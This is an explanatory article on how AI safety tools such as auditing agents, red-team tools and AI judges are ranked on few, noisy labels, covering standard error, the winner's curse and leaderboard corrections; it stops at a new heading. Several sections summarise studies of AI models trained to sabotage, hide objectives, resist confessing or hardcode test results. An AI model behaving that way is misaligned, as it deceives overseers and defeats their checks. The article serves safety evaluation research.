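# Ranking AI safety tools on few, noisy labels without rewarding luck

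## What are safety tools ranked on, and why are there so few good labels?

AI safety tools are programs and agents that look for unsafe behaviour in an AI model or judge whether a piece of behaviour is unsafe. AI developers run them on a model before releasing it, security teams run them on their own products, and researchers keep publishing new ones. People choosing among them can compare scores, which are the share of test cases each tool got right, and the tool with the highest score gets used and trusted more. But a score often rests on a few dozen cases or fewer, and the person or program that decides the correct answer for each case is sometimes wrong. So a tool usually reaches the top of a ranking through a mix of quality and luck.

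### Tools and their labels

A label is one verdict on one use of a tool. What the verdict is about depends on the tool.

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model, the target. It talks to the target, sometimes reads its internal activations, and then lists suspected problems. If researchers planted a flaw in the target, the label is whether the agent named that flaw. On an ordinary model, the label is whether a reported problem was real, which someone has to check.

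A red-team tool writes prompts meant to make the target do something it should refuse. Each attack goal yields one label, success or failure, and the attack success rate is the share of successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call whatever decides success the "judge", which may be a person, a simple text-matching rule or another AI model. They also point out that studies define attack success rate differently. Some count one try per goal and others count the best of many tries, which gives a higher number for the same attack.

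AI judges are also safety tools that people rank, and here the label is whether the judge's verdict on a response matches a human's. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared four AI judges on 200 responses with human labels, and the best agreed with the humans on 93%. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) had one annotator label 185 responses to check its judge, and left fuller human labelling to future work. Such checks typically use a couple of hundred human verdicts. Their size matters for other safety tools too, because AI judges produce most of the labels for those tools. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that different judges often contradict each other on the same input.

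### The score and the thing it estimates

A tool's true success rate is the share of cases it would get right if testing could go on without limit. People can only see its observed score, which is the share it got right on the cases that happen to have labels. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), one succeeding 65% of the time in a test and the other 40%. These scores are evidence that the first jailbreak is better, meaning that its true success rate is higher, but they don't prove it.

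The standard error measures how far an observed score typically strays from the true rate by chance. For a tool with true success rate p and n independent labels, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a tool is right 60% of the time and is scored on 24 labels, the standard error of its score is √(0.6 × 0.4/24) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Its observed score will land between 50% and 70% about two times in three, and occasionally near 40% or 80%. Halving the error to 5 points takes four times as many labels, or 96. If this tool is compared with one that is right 70% of the time, and each is scored on 24 labels, the worse tool will still score higher in roughly one comparison out of five.

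The formula assumes that the labels are correct and independent. Both assumptions often fail for safety tools, and the real uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives.

### Where the labels run out

Expert time is the most obvious shortage. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a test at the AI company Anthropic. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without teaching them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated auditing agent then produced about 2,100 transcripts, and one researcher, given two hours, correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs.

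That is a good result, but it rests on only five labels. An auditor with a true success rate of only 60% would also go five for five about 8% of the time. The standard error formula doesn't help here, because it gives zero for an observed score of 100%, which can't be right for five cases. The agent working alone had even fewer labels, surfacing one saboteur out of three. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but in the overall report and the average scores that evidence got lost among thousands of other transcripts.

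Human audits are also hard to repeat. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With one outcome per team, the observed success rate was 75%, with a standard error of about 22 points. The teams could not play again because they then knew the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published later in 2025, calls it near-impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results.

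Anthropic got around this by replacing the human players with agents, which can restart the same game any number of times. A single run of its investigator agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the solve rate to 42%. The two rates measure different things, so a ranking that compared one agent's single-run rate with another's pooled rate would be worthless.

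A thousand runs of one game measure precisely how often the agent solves that game, but not how well it would do on others. The researchers had also developed the agent on that game. Their separate red-teaming agent faced more variety and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but with ten labels the standard error is about 14 percentage points.

More variety requires more models with a known hidden flaw, and those are hard to make. Researchers call them model organisms, a term borrowed from biology. The flaw has to show up reliably, the model should not reveal it when asked, and everything else about the model should stay normal. The last requirement often isn't met. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 published models, each with a hidden decision rule, and found that the training had lowered their general chat quality to 86% of the original model's.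 Retraining them by another method restored much of the lost quality. It also changed the results of one of the nine tools they tested, the logit lens, which decodes a model's half-finished internal predictions into words. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had recovered most. In a second family of 19 models, it also tended to work better on models that stayed closer to their original in general knowledge. These are correlations across fairly small models, but they suggest that a tool's rank can depend on how the test was built.

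This shortage limits how well new tools can be tested. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose retraining a small fraction of a model's adjustable numbers on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster than one that doesn't. They tested the method on five pairs of models they had built themselves, seven AuditBench models and two publicly available models with known quirks, and it distinguished the flawed models from the unflawed ones in each setting. But they had picked the seven AuditBench models for showing their behaviour clearly. That is sensible for a first trial, but the results probably overstate how well the method would do on harder cases. They also say they have not compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

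The harms that people most want to catch are rare. If a model does something dangerous in one response out of 1,000, a test with 520 prompts, the size of the standard AdvBench set of harmful requests, would find no examples about 59% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that such a clean result is weak evidence of a lower harm rate. It is 0.77 times as likely if the rate is one in 1,000 as it is if the rate is half that, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence. Clean results are much more informative when harms are common. A clean run of 138 prompts halves the odds that a model's harm rate is one in 100 rather than one in 200, and 458 prompts cut those odds to a tenth of what they were.

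Kaur writes about evidence on models, but the same arithmetic applies to tools, because a tool can be labeled as catching a severe harm only when there is one to catch.

Kaur also points out that ranking red-team methods by attack success rate can reward a method that doesn't distinguish unsafe models from safe ones. If a method "succeeds" against 90% of both, its success rate is high, but its results don't help identify which kind of model was tested. Kane and colleagues found something similar. They tried ten standard attacks on their ten models, half of which had a planted behaviour, and had an AI judge read 100 responses for each combination, giving 10,000 verdicts in total. The planted behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the models that had it and the models that didn't.

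### AuditBench, the best-measured case

AuditBench is a big improvement on that. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, invented citations on AI safety topics, and scepticism towards AI regulation that shows only when specific laws come up.

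They planted every behaviour in two ways, training some models on example conversations (transcript-trained) and others on made-up documents describing the behaviour (document-trained). They then trained all the models not to confess, using either a milder method that showed the model only good, unrevealing answers or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. This produced four versions of each behaviour, for a total of 56 models.

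Every configuration uses the same auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments) and then submits ten guesses. An AI classifier scores the run as a success if any of the ten matches the planted behaviour. The default agent can only chat with the target. The other 12 configurations each add one tool, so the differences between the 13 scores measure what each tool adds. Each configuration is run 16 times on each target model, so each score is based on 896 runs.

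| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion: the target continues raw text, outside any chat | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling: the target writes the *user's* message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling: the agent dictates the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
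| Results from Petri, an open-source auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: altering the target's activations to push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time, runs them all and returns the results. With this scaffolding, three techniques that had added nothing became the three best tools on the list. The agent did considerably better without honesty steering.

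If all 896 runs were independent, the standard error of each score would be about 1.6 points. Text completion's 22.5-point lead over the default agent is far too large to be explained by that error, but the 1.6-point gap between user sampling and prefilling could easily be chance. The uncertainty about how these tools would do on new models is greater than the standard error suggests, because the 16 attempts on one model tend to succeed or fail together.

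The order of the tools changes with the target model, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a single ranking. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment and 82.6% on those with the stronger. Its overall score was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the transcript-trained half. That makes sense, because a model that learned its behaviour from documents is likely to reveal it when asked to continue a document. If the benchmark had contained fewer document-trained models, the tool's winning margin would have shrunk.

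The hardest group is the transcript-trained models with the stronger concealment. On these models, 9 of the 12 tools scored below the default agent, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Each score comes from 224 runs, which gives a standard error of nearly 3 points even if we generously assume the runs are independent. So there is no good evidence that any of the tools helps on these models. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which way of building test models comes closest to the difficulty of auditing future AI systems, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of test models.

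A tool's measured performance also depends on which behaviour was planted. Overall, the agent did slightly worse with Petri's results than the default agent did without them. But it spotted models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 for the default agent. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 of 64 runs, against 60 for the default agent. Petri's stock scenarios, which were used in these tests, were mostly about high-stakes sabotage and had little to do with the planted behaviours, so its rank reflects that mismatch at least as much as its quality.

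AuditBench does not measure false alarms. All 56 targets have a planted flaw and the agent gets ten guesses, so a tool is not penalized for raising unfounded suspicions. Treutlein and colleagues included two benign models in their much smaller test, and a ranking meant to guide real audits would need many benign models.

### Good evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator agent. They ran each tool on a fixed set of inputs and checked whether the output revealed the planted behaviour. These standalone tests need few resources, which makes them useful during development, but they were poor predictors of how much a tool helps an agent. The researchers called this discrepancy the tool-to-agent gap.

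Part of the explanation is that agents often don't use their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Some tools also distract agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the target about a third as many questions as the default agent did, and half of those agents spent their questions on irrelevant ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Under honesty steering, the targets' answers often included confessions to faults the targets did not have, and the agent investigated those faults.

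Even sound evidence may not lead to the right guess. One target model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into recognisable concepts, found features about the input format of competitive programming problems. The agents that received this strong hint kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

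So the two kinds of test measure different things, and a tool maker could truthfully advertise whichever result looks better. For someone choosing a tool for an auditing agent, the agent's success rate is the better guide. But it measures the tool only as used by one particular agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. The tools might well rank differently with a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5.

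When Sheshadri and colleagues announced AuditBench in March 2026, the default agent scored about 37%. They later scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts and found that in about a fifth of them, the target had continued past the end of its own answer and made up a reply from the user. Nearly all these cases came from models with the stronger concealment training, and a bug in the training data caused them. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment, which produced the current figures, including the 35.5%.

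### Leaderboards for models, star counts for tools

Most public safety leaderboards rank AI models rather than safety tools. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has reports on 78 models and compares them on 17 benchmarks. In its public competition of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the models' safeguards and succeeded 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time. No ranking of auditing agents or red-team tools is based on nearly as many labels. Much of the measured evidence on how rankings go wrong therefore comes from model leaderboards, and applying it to tools requires some caution.

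People choosing a tool often go by popularity instead. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares 16 products. For the open-source ones, it lists the licence, the date of the latest release and the number of stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Promptfoo has the most stars, about 27,000, followed by garak with about 10,000. Agent Security Index says that it has no test results yet and that the list is not a ranking by score. Starring a project bookmarks it, and people can do that without ever running the tool.

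## Why does the top scorer usually do worse next time?

Suppose a safety tool gets 16 of its 20 labelled cases right, and no other tool in the ranking does better. On its next 20 cases it will probably score below 80%, even if nobody has changed the tool or the test. Some of those 16 successes came from luck, and luck doesn't carry over to new cases. The expected drop depends on how much the tools truly differ and how many labels each one has.

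### A score is a true rate plus luck

Each observed score is a sum:

observed score = true success rate + noise

The noise is the luck of which cases the tool happened to get, and it averages out to zero if the labels are correct.

Scores within a group of tools spread out because the tools differ and because their luck differs. The luck has no connection with quality, so the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

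variance of scores = variance of true rates + variance of noise

The reliability, r, is the share of the total that comes from true differences:

r = variance of true rates / variance of scores

If r is 1, the scores contain no noise. If r is 0, the tools are all equally good and only luck separates them.

To predict a tool's true rate from its score, start at the group average and move some of the way towards the score. The right distance comes from the slope of the best straight-line prediction, which is the covariance of true rates and scores divided by the variance of scores. Since the noise is unrelated to the true rates, that covariance is just the variance of the true rates. So the slope is r:

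expected true rate = mean + r × (score − mean)

Psychologists use the same formula to interpret test results. *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* (Schmukle, 2025) gives the example of a person who scores 70 on a test with an average of 50 and a reliability (r) of 0.5. The person's expected true score is 60, because people with high scores are more likely to have had good luck than bad. Schmukle gives the correlation between scores and errors as √(1 − r), which is zero only for a perfectly reliable test.

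Luck on the retest also averages zero, so the formula gives the expected retest score too. Entries picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average next time, an effect called regression to the mean.

In an invented population of tools, true success rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. They follow a Beta(6,4) distribution, a hump-shaped curve between 0 and 100%, with a variance of 0.0218. With 20 labels per tool, noise adds an average variance of 0.0109, so r is 0.0218/0.0327, or two thirds. A tool that scores 80% therefore has an expected true rate of 60 + ⅔ × 20, or about 73%. For n labels per tool, r in this population is n/(n + 10).

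That 73% is the average true rate of tools with this score. Their true rates have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and roughly one in five are above 80%.

Ordinary error bars don't solve the problem, because people usually centre them on the observed score. Schmukle simulated a million test-takers and built 95% confidence intervals that way. The intervals contained the true score 95% of the time for people with average scores. For people whose scores were two standard deviations from the average, they contained it only 87% of the time at a reliability of 0.5, and 70% at a reliability of 0.1. Extreme scores are concentrated at the top of a ranking, so error bars there are especially likely to miss the true score.

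### Twenty tools with no real difference

Suppose 20 tools all have a true success rate of 60%, and each is scored on its own 20 labels. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or 11 points. Any one tool has about a 5% chance of getting 16 or more cases right, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 65%. On average, the top scorer gets 15.9 right, or just under 80%, and the bottom scorer gets 7.9, or just under 40%. Luck produces this whole 40-point spread, even though the ranking appears to separate excellent tools from poor ones.

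So the top tool's score overstates its true rate by about 20 points on average. This excess is called the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) defines it for leaderboards as the expected difference between the top entry's observed score and its true score. The paper also points out that, among equally good entries, the scores near the top of the ranking are too high and those near the bottom are too low.

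The winner's curse can occur even when some tools are better than others. If a contest is repeated many times, the top score is always at least as high as the score of the truly best tool, and that tool's scores average its true rate. No winner can have a higher true rate than the best tool. So, on average, the top score is at least as high as the winner's true rate, and it is strictly higher if luck ever lets another tool outscore the best one.

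The excess grows slowly with the number of tools. The chance that a tool's luck exceeds z standard errors shrinks roughly like e^(−z²/2). With J tools, the luckiest one should be near the point where J × e^(−z²/2) has fallen to 1, which gives

z ≈ √(2 ln J)

This comes to 2.4 standard errors for 20 tools and 3.7 for 1,000. The rule is too high at these sizes, where the exact averages for bell-shaped noise are 1.9 and 3.2, but it shows how slowly the excess grows with the number of tools. The number of labels has a stronger effect. The standard error falls as 1/√n, so quadrupling the labels halves the excess.

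The table gives the average excess in percentage points when every tool has a true success rate of 60%.

| Number of tools | 20 labels each | 80 labels each | 320 labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 17 | 9 |

Going from 20 tools to 1,000 adds only 12 points at 20 labels each.

These figures assume that luck affects each tool's score independently, which is often too pessimistic. Many benchmarks test every tool on the same cases, so an unusually easy set raises all the scores together without helping one tool overtake another. If the noise in any two tools' scores has a correlation of 0.5, the excess shrinks by a factor of √0.5, from 20 points to about 14. Xu and colleagues allow for such correlations and prove that the excess among tied entries still falls as 1/√n. They estimate the excess at between 0.1 and 3.9 points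 on 14 public benchmarks for language models.

### When the tools really differ

Luck matters most when the tools are equal. Suppose the 20 tools come from the mixed population instead, again with 20 labels each. The top score now averages 90%, because some of the tools are truly good. The winner's true rate averages 60 + ⅔ × 30, or 80%. The excess is 10 points, half of what it was for equal tools. In a population like this one, where the straight-line formula holds exactly,

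winner's curse = (1 − r) × (average top score − mean)

A typical winner here gets 18 of 20 cases right. On 20 new cases, it has a 72% chance of doing worse, a 15% chance of doing equally well and a 13% chance of doing better.

The best forecast from a score depends on how much the tools truly differ. A tool that scores 80% has an expected true rate of 73% in the mixed population but 60% among the equal tools. A forecaster who doesn't know how much the tools differ has to estimate it from all their scores together.

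### Regression, the curse and the fallacy

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes the winner's curse as one case of regression to the mean. Regression to the mean affects every score that is far from the average, high or low, and doesn't require a competition. If a company tests a single new tool and it scores 80%, the company should still expect its next score to fall back towards the average for tools of its kind.

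The winner's curse concerns the top-ranked tool, and it grows with the number of tools competing. If 1,000 tools from the mixed population enter the ranking instead of 20, a tool that scored 80% still has an expected true rate of 73%. But the winner will have a higher score, with more luck in it.

Neither idea means that the tools are becoming more alike. If 20 equally good tools take a new test every month, the top score will be about 80% each month, but 19 times out of 20 it will belong to a different tool than the month before.

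The regression fallacy, by contrast, is a mistake about causes. People see an extreme result return to normal and attribute the change to whatever they did in between. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes flight instructors who noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for an excellent landing and better after harsh criticism for a bad one. The instructors concluded that criticism works and praise doesn't. But an excellent landing is partly luck, so the next one will usually be worse whatever the instructor says.

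The same thing can happen to a team that maintains a safety tool. Suppose the team scores the tool on 20 new cases every month, and its true success rate stays at 60%. Whenever the score is 50% or lower, which happens in about one month out of four, the team rewrites the tool's instructions, but the rewrites have no effect. The score averages 46% in the bad months and 60% in the months that follow them, so the rewrites seem to add 14 points. The score goes up after 84% of them. After a year or two, the team would seem to have good evidence that it can repair the tool.

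*Francis Galton and regression to the mean* (Senn, 2011) shows how selective follow-up can make untreated people appear to improve. Senn simulated two blood pressure readings for 1,000 people who received no treatment, and the average for the whole group stayed about the same. But 285 people had a high first reading, and their average fell by more than 2 mmHg. A doctor who called back only those 285 would see an improvement and would never see the people whose pressure had gone from normal to high. Scores based on 20 labels are very noisy, and *Regression to the mean* (Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson, 2005) reports that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurements get noisier.

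The fallacy can also make a good tool look outdated. A company adopts the top tool in a ranking, its score drops from 90% to 80%, and someone concludes that AI developers have fixed the weaknesses it used to find. That may be true, but in the mixed population a winner's score would drop that much on average even if the models it tests hadn't changed.

Senn's remedy is a control group, because untreated cases regress too. This is easier with software than with patients, because a team can run the old and new versions of a tool on the same fresh cases and credit the fix only with the difference between their scores. The comparison also accounts for cases having become harder. The difference is still noisy, so the team needs enough labels to detect an improvement of the size it hopes for.

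### Heights, oil leases and business decisions

The scientist Francis Galton discovered regression to the mean while studying heredity, first in seeds and then in people. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then averaged each couple's heights. The children's heights differed from the population average by only two thirds as much as their parents' average did.

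Galton thought this happened because a child inherits partly from distant ancestors, who are average as a group. He compared their influence to water diluting wine. But he also saw the same pattern going from children to parents. The mid-parent height of unusually tall men differs from the average by only about a third as much as the men's own height does. Dilution by ancestors can't explain why these parents are closer to average than their sons.

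Galton's better explanation for the backward pattern was that people of average height are so numerous that an exceptionally tall or short man is more often the somewhat exceptional son of fairly ordinary parents than a typical son of very exceptional ones. Similarly, a score of 90% in the mixed population usually comes from a good tool with a lucky result, because tools with a true rate of 90% or more are rare.

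Thaler (1988) traces the winner's curse to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who described it in 1971. When companies bid for drilling rights, each estimates how much the oil is worth. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest bidder tends to be a company that estimated too high. According to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why the Winners in an Auction Often Overpay*, the engineers found that the winners in one auction could have bid a third less and still won four out of five of the leases they sought. *On Competitive Bidding* later tested their hypothesis in a mathematical model and found that it holds much more generally. The oil under a tract is worth much the same to every bidder, so differences between the estimates are mostly error, as with the scores of 20 equal tools.

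Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, extended the idea from auctions to decisions in general. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are equally good and the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average.

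### When the effect is small

Large gaps between the options' true values reduce the curse, because luck then rarely changes the winner. In a correction to their 2006 paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give the excess for three options with evenly spaced true values. It falls from 0.85 standard errors when the options are equal to 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard error apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. The original paper gave 0.22 at one standard error because of a simulation mistake, so gaps help less than first reported. For tools with a true rate near 60% and 20 labels each, three standard errors is a gap of 33 percentage points. With 2,000 labels each, it is just over 3 points.

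More labels help even when the gaps between tools are modest. In the mixed population, 90 labels per tool raise the reliability to 0.9 and cut the winner's curse among 20 tools from 10 points to less than 3. Comparing fewer tools also reduces the winner's curse. It is 6 points for two equal tools with 20 labels each, and zero when someone tests a single tool and reports the result whatever it is.

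AuditBench looks good by these standards. Its top configuration leads the next by 4.8 points, which is three standard errors if the 896 runs behind each score are independent. Under the same assumption, if all 13 configurations had been equally good, luck would have raised the top score by less than 3 points on average. The runs aren't fully independent, so luck could have a larger effect than these figures imply.

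Few audits by human experts have nearly that many labels. If a tool from the mixed population has only one label and it is a success, its observed score is 100%. That score has a reliability of 1/11, so the tool's expected true success rate is only 64%.

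## How far do real leaderboards overstate their leaders?

Researchers can easily calculate the winner's curse for an invented population, where they choose the true success rates, but on a real leaderboard they have to estimate it from the scores alone. Xu and colleagues did this for 14 benchmarks that rank language models and agents on ordinary work, such as fixing software or serving customers. None of the benchmarks ranks safety tools, but five belong to the SWE-bench family, where each entry is a language model together with the agent program that runs it. An auditing agent has the same two parts, so the results are a reasonable guide to tools tested on a similar number of cases.

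### Rerunning the contest on paper

Ideally, someone would rerun the whole contest many times on fresh tasks and see how far the winner's score typically exceeds its true rate. Fresh tasks are expensive, so Xu and colleagues draw new contests from the old tasks, a technique called the bootstrap. They start with a table that has a row for each task and a column for each entry, and take these steps:

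1. Draw m rows at random, where m is smaller than the number of tasks, N. The same row can come up more than once.
2. Score all the entries on the drawn tasks and rank them again.
3. Take the new winner's score on the draw and subtract its score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N) and subtract the result from the published top score.

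Step 3 treats each entry's score on the full benchmark as its true score. The new winner usually scores higher on the draw than on the full benchmark, and the difference is the luck that helped it win. Because each draw takes whole rows, an easy draw raises every entry's score together, as an easy test would. The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on. Each correction applies to whichever entry holds that place.

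The draws are smaller than the benchmark because of near ties. Suppose two entries are equally good, but one leads by a point through luck. In full-sized draws, that point counts as a real difference, so the leader comes first too often and the estimated excess is too small. Smaller draws are noisier, so the accidental lead matters less. The extra noise also inflates the excess, and the factor √(m/N) in the last step corrects for this.

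Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, which for 500 tasks gives 268 tasks per draw and a factor of 0.73. They show that this is a compromise by simulating two models on 500 tasks. When the models' true rates are half a point apart, the worse one wins 43% of the time, and the winner's score is 1.2 points too high on average. The correction reduces that excess to 0.2 points. When the true rates are 10 points apart, there is almost no excess to remove, but the correction still subtracts 0.2 points. Draws of 41 tasks work better for the near tie but subtract 0.8 points from the clear winner.

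### Corrections on 14 benchmarks

The correction to the top score is larger than 1 point on 7 of the 14 benchmarks. The table shows 8 of the 14, and its last column counts the entries that the data can't clearly separate from the leader.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
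| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8% | 77.3% | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

The two largest corrections are on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks, but the size of the correction also depends on how close the top scores are. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom both have 114 tasks and seven entries, yet the correction is 2.2 points for Retail and 0.2 for Telecom. Telecom's leader is clearly ahead, and luck can have little effect on its score of 98%.

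SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. In February 2026, two agents shared first place at 79.2%, both running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The correction of 0.9 points equals four or five problems. The record rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and 7 of those gains were smaller than the correction.

So a developer who announces a new record after such a gain may have a better agent, but the gain alone is poor evidence of that. The comparison is rough because Xu and colleagues estimated the excess only for the leaders of February 2026, not for earlier record-holders. A series of small gains can also add up to an improvement that luck can't explain.

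A larger benchmark would help, but slowly. Reducing the excess from 0.9 points to 0.3 would take about 4,500 tasks.

### How well the correction works

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, ranked the entries on one half and scored them again on the other, repeating this 200 times per benchmark. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's average score on the first half differed from its average on the second by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. For second to fifth place, the correction removed about half of the error. The uncorrected errors are larger than the corrections in the table partly because the excess in a winner's score is about 1.4 times as large on half a benchmark as on a whole one.

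The correction was much less accurate on some benchmarks. On the LiveBench instruction test, where each half had 25 tasks, the winner scored 7.8 points lower on the second half, but the correction subtracted only 4.6. On Tau2 Airline, also with 25 tasks per half, the winner dropped 4.4 points and the correction subtracted 5.9. The correction increased the winner's average error on two of the 14 benchmarks.

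These 25-task halves are the study's closest match to a safety tool with a few dozen labels. For such tools, a drop of 4 to 8 points is a more realistic estimate of how far the leader's score might fall than the 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Xu and colleagues also simulated 100 benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew every entry's true rate. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average before the correction and 0.21 points too high after it. But the typical error on a single benchmark (the root mean square) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. Most of the random error remains, so a corrected score can easily still be a point or two off.

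The same simulation included three rival corrections: a bootstrap with full-sized draws, sample splitting and empirical Bayes. Empirical Bayes uses all the scores to estimate how much the entries truly differ, then pulls each score towards the group average accordingly. Xu and colleagues report that their own method generally performed well among the four. Unlike their method, their version of empirical Bayes ignores that all the entries face the same tasks and assumes that the true rates follow a beta distribution. But their method needs the result of every entry on every task, and many published rankings give only totals. The comparison used 500 tasks per entry, so it is weak evidence about which method is better for tools with 20 labels each.

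The resampling method assumes that tasks are independent draws from one large pool. Problems from the same software project may be alike, so Xu and colleagues also resampled them in groups. This barely changed the correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified, but other benchmarks, including Tau2 Telecom, could be more sensitive to the assumption.

The method treats each entry's answers and each judge's verdicts as fixed, so it doesn't account for luck in a particular run or for wrong labels. It also can't detect whether a model trained on the test tasks, or whether a developer tried many versions in private and published only the best. A public leaderboard could therefore overstate its leaders by more than these corrections.

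### How many entries could be first?

Each redrawn contest produces a full ranking, so Xu and colleagues could count how often each entry landed in each position. These counts bear on whether the right entry is on top, which a corrected top score doesn't show. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%.

The same counts give a rank interval, the range of positions that an entry could plausibly hold given the noise. Xu and colleagues use the middle 80% of an entry's draws. This interval runs from 1st to 6th for both leaders, and from 5th to 21st for two entries that tied for 9th.

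They then group entries into tiers, starting from the top and adding entries to a tier as long as all its rank intervals share at least one position. On SWE-bench Verified, the top tier has 13 entries, which could all plausibly be 6th. The tier grows when people want more certainty, to 24 entries with 95% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals. Entries in the same tier may still differ in quality, but the test can't settle their order. The top tier has more than one entry on 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

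*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) tests whether the top-ranked model is really the best. In data modelled on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, the reported winner was the true best between 0% and 58% of the time. The paper recommends publishing a set of plausible winners, using a method called multiple comparisons with the best. This method compares each model with its strongest rivals on the same prompts and excludes it only if it trails by more than luck could explain. It adjusts for the number of comparisons, so the set contains the true best model at least 95% of the time. On many benchmarks, these sets contained between 8 and 35 models.

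This matters less to someone who only wants a good tool. If 20 tools are almost equally good, the winner is unlikely to be the best, but it will be almost as good. In the simulated near tie, the model that was half a point worse still won 43% of the time. The harm comes when people pay more for the winner, or stop considering its rivals, because they believe its lead is real.

The method of calculating rank intervals also matters. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) simulated models with tied true scores and found that intervals from a bootstrap contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for their own intervals. This result doesn't refute Xu and colleagues' intervals, which come from a different bootstrap that uses smaller draws designed to handle ties.

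Neuhof and Benjamini compare every pair of models on the same cases and count the clear wins and losses. If 3 of 20 models are clearly better than a given model and 10 are clearly worse, that model ranks somewhere between 4th and 10th. They do this separately for each task, meaning a whole dataset with many cases. To get an interval for the model's rank on a new task of the same general kind, they sort the upper and lower ends of its intervals across tasks and discard a few of the most extreme.

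An interval like this would help anyone choosing an auditing tool, because the order of the tools on AuditBench changed with the target model. But it requires many different tasks. To cover a tool's rank on a new task 90% of the time, with the permitted 10% error split equally between noise within tasks and variation across them, the method needs at least 39 tasks. With fewer, the interval covers every position. AuditBench has 14 planted behaviours. If each counts as a task and the allowance for noise within tasks stays at 5%, the best available guarantee is about 82%.

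### Hacking agents on 100 labs

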